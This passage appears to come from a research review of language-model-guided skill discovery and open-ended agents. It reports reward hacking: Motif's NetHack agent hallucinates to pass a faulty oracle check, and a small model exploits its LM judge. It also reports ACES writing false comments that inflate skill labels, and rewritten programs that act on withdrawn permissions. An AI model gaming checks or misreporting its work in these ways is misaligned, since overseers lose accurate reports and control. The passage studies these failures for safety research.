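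Testing whether skills are useful for later tasks also becomes less informative as models get stronger. An archive of single button presses was a far-fetched example when language models could not play, but the better a model plays with buttons alone, the less its success shows about the skills it received. Experiments need to compare the same model with and without the skills, as Cupiał and colleagues did.

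### An environment that nobody has written about

Results on NetHack cannot show whether a model is discovering skills or remembering them, since current models probably know the game's conventions. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using invented puzzle games, in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between turns. With that software and the maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

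This ability is recent and varies widely between models. ARC Prize's scores for the other companies' models released in September 2026 range from 3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 72% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Earlier models had shown little sign of the ability. Epoch AI tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the card game Earthborne Rangers and found that scores had risen over a year only because newer models started out better. It found no evidence that they learned faster during play.

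Astra's results suggest that CODE-SHARP's trouble with iron tools is not a permanent limit of language models. A model that can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game could probably learn a new recipe if it saw what happened when the agent tried the old one. But every ARC-AGI-3 game has a fixed goal, and ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended. They test whether a model can work out the goal, whereas skill discovery also requires choosing what to learn without one. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, a 2026 study of agents in Minecraft, found that frontier models were increasingly held back by failing to recognise what they did not know, and that the best succeeded on only 26% of its tasks.

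A better test of skill discovery could use three versions of a crafting game as rich as Craftax. The first would have familiar objects that behave as expected. The second would have the same rules but made-up names, and the third would have familiar names but rules that contradict them, so that wood might break stone. The system would receive no source code and would have to learn from the agent's experience. If it truly discovers skills, it should eventually find about as many in each version. If it relies on recall, it should do best in the first and worst in the third. New rules for every run would keep later models from memorising the answers.

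People would then set the standard for what is meaningful. One group would play the second version without instructions and record what they chose to do, producing a list that neither the system nor its designers had access to. Another group would watch clips of skills drawn at random from the archive, mixed with clips of human players, of a method that only maximises coverage, and of deliberately pointless behaviour. For each clip, they would judge, without knowing its source, whether the skill was worth keeping and whether they had already seen it.

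Having people judge a random sample of skills would reveal padded archives that matching against a list would miss. Suppose one archive has 50 skills, of which people would keep 40, and another has 1,000, of which they would keep 60. The second might well match more items on a list, but in a random sample of 50 clips from each, people would keep all 40 good skills from the first and only about three from the second.

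The same language model should also play the game directly, with the same budget, and name and demonstrate the skills it finds. If people rated those skills as highly as the trained agent's, and the model could repeat them on request, training a separate agent would be hard to justify in that game. The human ratings would take less than three hours of work in total if five people each spent 20 seconds on each of 100 clips, compared with about three days for CODE-SHARP's long run.

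## How language-model guidance produces unintended behaviour

A success rate does not show how an agent succeeded. In NetHack's oracle task, which Klissarov and colleagues used to test Motif, the agent earns a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon, and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on that reward alone, or with standard novelty bonuses, made no meaningful progress. When the researchers added Motif's reward, which they had fitted to a language model's preferences, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, even though it almost never went past the first level.

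### Finding the oracle by hallucinating

The agent finds another way to trigger the reward. It survives, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse. While the player hallucinates, NetHack draws monsters as other, randomly chosen characters. The agent then approaches a monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacks first. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the game eventually draws the monster as the oracle. The task's success check depends on which character appears next to the player, so it registers a success.

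In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case but give the success rate as 40% instead of 30%. They add that earlier algorithms tested in this environment had not found the loophole.

To test whether Motif could do the intended task, Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that a hallucinating agent could not pass it. Motif still solved this version, though less often. The correction was simple, but the researchers learned it was necessary only by looking at what the agent was doing.

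Another agent avoided the exploit without any correction to the check. The researchers had reworded the language model's prompt and trained this agent on the resulting preferences. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", requested a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. The agent went down the dungeon to look for the oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the task of maximising the game score.

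Neither prompt mentions the oracle, hallucination or eating corpses. Someone comparing them could not have predicted which would lead to the exploit, so careful wording is not a reliable way to prevent it.

### Two rewards and a faulty check

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. Two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own lead to unwanted behaviour when an agent maximises their sum. In the oracle task, the sum was

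$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{int}} + 10\,r_{\text{task}},$$

where $r_{\text{int}}$ is Motif's reward. A message with a Motif reward of 2 adds 0.2 to the total, while finding the oracle adds 500, as much as 2,500 such messages.

These numbers suggest how the agent could have learned the exploit, although the researchers did not trace how it happened. At first the task reward is out of reach, so the agent learns to fight and survive from Motif's reward. The highest-scoring messages included reports of kills and the game's questions about whether to eat a corpse. An agent that seeks such messages will occasionally eat a yellow mold. After this leads to a few successes, the task reward outweighs everything else and reinforces the whole sequence.

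However, the task reward was probably not harmless on its own, because its success check was faulty from the start. The agent trained only on that reward never found the oracle by any route, so its behaviour does not show what the reward encourages. Dharna and colleagues attribute the exploit to better exploration, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

Training another capable explorer on the task reward without a language model would help show whether Motif's reward contributed to the exploit. The agent could start from recordings of human players, as earlier methods that made progress on the task did. If it also learned to hallucinate the oracle, the faulty check would be enough to explain the exploit. If it went down the dungeon instead, that would suggest Motif's reward had contributed more than general ability.

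A more capable judge might not have prevented the exploit. Agents found the oracle much more consistently with preferences from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with those from the smaller versions. With the default prompt, agents mostly succeeded by hallucinating, so the largest model's preferences probably led to the exploit most consistently.

### From an intention to a policy

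In methods like Motif, a person's intention goes through several steps before it affects what an agent does, and each step can add an error. The first step is writing a prompt. No prompt can list everything a player would object to, and the Monster Slayer prompt did not exclude pets. A person can also accidentally reverse the meaning, as nearly happened with FoG's test for flipping.

When applying a prompt, Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages. With some prompts, it also described interactions that the messages did not contain, and the researchers chose the prompt wording partly to prevent this.

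Motif uses a small network to turn the language model's comparisons of messages into a reward, including for messages that the model never compared. It gives no reward for the less preferred half of messages, so an agent is not penalised for kicking its pet kitten.

Finally, the agent trains on the fitted reward, often combined with another reward. The combination can have effects that are not apparent from the prompt or the judgements. In HaSD, for example, a negative weight on the preference reward would make the agent seek what people dislike.

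Researchers can check these steps separately, by comparing some of the model's judgements with human ones or by listing the messages with the highest rewards. The list that Klissarov and colleagues published includes messages about opened doors, dead monsters and a hidden passage, and two questions about whether to eat a corpse. Those questions hint at one step of the exploit, but the list does not mention yellow molds, hallucination or the oracle, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect the rest. Checking the steps separately can therefore miss a problem that appears only when an agent trains on the result.

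### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

A language-model judge can be right nearly all the time and still reward mostly unwanted behaviour. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 behaviours, of which 10 are what the designer wanted. The judge accepts 9 of those 10, and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 990, or about 10. It is right about 99% of the time, but more than half of the behaviours it accepts are unwanted. Training then makes the accepted behaviours more frequent. If the unwanted ones are easier to perform, they will displace the wanted ones.

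Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's mistakes training exploits first. They trained a small language model on maths problems, and its only reward came from another language model that judged the answers. Earlier work had identified 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept. The researchers used fine-tuning to make the small model produce these answers occasionally, then calculated what they call the exposure of each kind:

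$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model produces it}\times\text{how often the judge accepts it}.$$

Each training step used 256 answers. If the model produces one kind of worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts half of them, that kind earns about five rewards per step. If the model produces another kind only 0.3% of the time, it earns less than one reward per step, even if the judge accepts 90% of them.

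The small model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. It first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs, but the kind the judge accepted most often in only six. Higher judge accuracy did little to prevent exploitation. On hard problems, the small model exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 before training in all three runs, but exploited one with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one.

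Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and an accepted worthless answer therefore gained more of an advantage over the others. The oracle task is similar because the intended route almost never leads to a reward. By this analogy, Motif's reward probably led the agent more often into a situation where the check fails, without changing the check itself. The comparison is loose because Lyu and colleagues used one small text model and deliberately taught it the worthless answers. Without that teaching, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps.

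Search methods can exploit a judge in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe a system that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. It archived the prompts for which a classifier gave the highest probability of an unsafe answer. Some of these prompts were so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. A judge that made comparisons instead of giving scores was harder to mislead. Motif also starts with comparisons, but it converts them into a fixed scoring function before the agent trains, so it may lose some of this advantage.

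### What captions leave out

Some mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's ability. If two states have the same caption, $c(s_1)=c(s_2)$, then any reward that depends only on the caption is the same for both:

$$r(c(s_1)) = r(c(s_2)).$$

Hussonnois and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. If the caption is "the glass is on the table", even a perfect judge has no basis for preferring a safer way of carrying it.

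The oracle check had a visual form of this fault because it relied on the displayed character, which is the same for a real oracle and a hallucinated one. NetHack shows at the bottom of the screen that the player is hallucinating, but the check did not use this. Motif's reward network could not have used it either, because it received only the message. Adding detail to a caption helps, but someone has to know in advance which details will matter.

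Captions can also be false. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills needed to solve them. The system uses these labels to fill an archive with varied puzzles. In one experiment that began with only three puzzles, the first model added comments falsely stating that simple programs required advanced skills. The second model repeated these claims in its labels, so the archive appeared far more varied than it was. Giving the second model only the code solved the problem. A skill archive that relies on descriptions has the same weakness, and the misleading descriptions in CODE-SHARP's kitchen experiments may have had a similar effect.

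### Interesting skills can be harmful

In the oracle task, the designers knew which behaviour they wanted, so they could recognise the exploit. An open-ended system has no fixed target against which to compare behaviour. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the explicit incentive usually expresses the objective directly, as when an agent is rewarded for running. In open-ended search, it is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good.

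Ecoffet and colleagues argue that influencing a search indirectly makes its outcome harder to control. Their main example is biological evolution. The pressure to survive and reproduce gave people hunger, which helped their ancestors but now contributes to obesity where food is plentiful. Similarly, in skill discovery, a designer may hope for safe and useful skills while the method rewards novelty and learning progress. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested using models of human preferences to guide the search, as OMNI later did with a language model, but offered few confident recommendations.

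Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, base their argument on the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues. An open-ended system will always eventually produce something that today's observer would find harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues write the expected harm from a future skill $A$ as

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[h(A)\mid M_t\right],$$

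where $h$ measures harm and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$. A skill is acceptable if this value is below a chosen limit. A system may produce acceptable skills for a long time and then one that exceeds the limit, so approving the early skills does not guarantee that later ones are safe.

Under this definition, an open-ended system must surprise an observer, but it need not cause harm. Few people could predict CODE-SHARP's ninetieth skill from its first ten, yet none of its skills can affect anything outside the game. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. The argument therefore supports checking agents repeatedly and limiting what they can affect, as Sheth and colleagues recommend, but it does not show that open-ended systems are impossible to control.

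Sheth and colleagues also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. They give examples but no proof. FoG's results are consistent with this claim, since its cheetah flipped less than METRA's and covered about as much ground, but training took 1.5 times as long.

A filter for interesting tasks can let harmful ones through. In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to mean roughly worthwhile and sufficiently new. Suppose a household robot has learned to open drawers and press buttons. Disabling the smoke alarm would be new and learnable, so OMNI could classify it as interesting. The robot would then practise this skill far more than opening a fourth drawer, which OMNI would classify as boring. A language model might reject disabling the alarm as not worthwhile, but OMNI's experiments did not test this because all their tasks were harmless. Zhang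 and colleagues say that the benefits of more powerful AI depend on solving the problems of AI safety.

Designers could easily add a separate question about harm and reduce the weight of any task that fails it. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark called selective discovery that could test such a filter. The system receives a list of behaviours to find and another to avoid, and must master the first without discovering good solutions for the second. In a simpler version, it must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This version counts attempts as well as finished skills, which matters because a robot can cause damage while practising a skill that never enters the archive.

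### What people can inspect before training

Language guidance may still be safer than unguided search, because it directs the agent towards behaviour that people recognise. Motif's agent killed its pet far less often than the agent trained on NetHack's score, although the prompt's instructions did not mention pets. HaSD's learned preferences also steered robots away from hazards, but those preferences came from programs and people, so this result is not evidence about a language model's judgement.

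People can also read goals and programs written in words before training begins, which they can't do with a numerical skill code. At five minutes per skill, a person could review the 90 skills from one of CODE-SHARP's long runs in seven and a half hours. Reviewing LMA3's 9,000 goals at ten seconds each would take 25 hours, and ten seconds is enough time to read a goal but not to think through its consequences.

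Readers can easily catch some faults, such as treating a nearly closed gripper as proof that it is holding a cube. The faults in CODE-SHARP's tests for killing monsters were harder to spot, because the reader had to know that the game removes monsters that are out of view. The goal of finding the oracle was clear, but it did not specify how the agent would reach the oracle.

A program that passes every test can become unsafe when the rules change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs to make them more efficient. The programs had to check for permission before taking a protected action. Some rewritten programs stored a permission and reused it until the local record changed, and these passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone withdraw permission at a higher level without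 changing the local record. The programs continued to act on the stored permission after it was withdrawn.

In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because the archive still ranked programs by their old scores, even though each of those archives also contained a correct program. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules and continued the search, none of the 48 selected programs failed the original tests, but three were still unsafe on a separate set with new combinations of events.

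These failures support the claim that approval can go out of date, although they arose because the researchers changed the rules, not because the system produced something new. Systems with skill archives also keep using programs approved earlier. CODE-SHARP's revisions cannot change a success test, so a faulty test stays in the archive. Retesting learned skills would take longer than retesting small programs, because the agent has to perform each skill again.

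Two other papers examine language-model agents that change through their own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studies risks that arise without a malicious user, and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) looks for the mechanisms that make such agents less safe. Open-ended search can also improve safety by generating varied tests that expose a system's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but argue that the same methods can produce failures outside the range anyone has tested.

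The experiments with OMNI-EPIC and CODE-SHARP cannot settle the disagreement, because their simulated worlds contained little that a person would call harmful. HaSD's experiments did measure harm, but the researchers chose the hazards in advance. A more informative experiment would run CODE-SHARP in a simulated kitchen where knives can injure people and stoves can start fires. Reviewers would read each program before training and mark the ones they considered dangerous. Comparing their marks with what the agent later did would show how much harm they missed, and whether they missed more as the archive grew.
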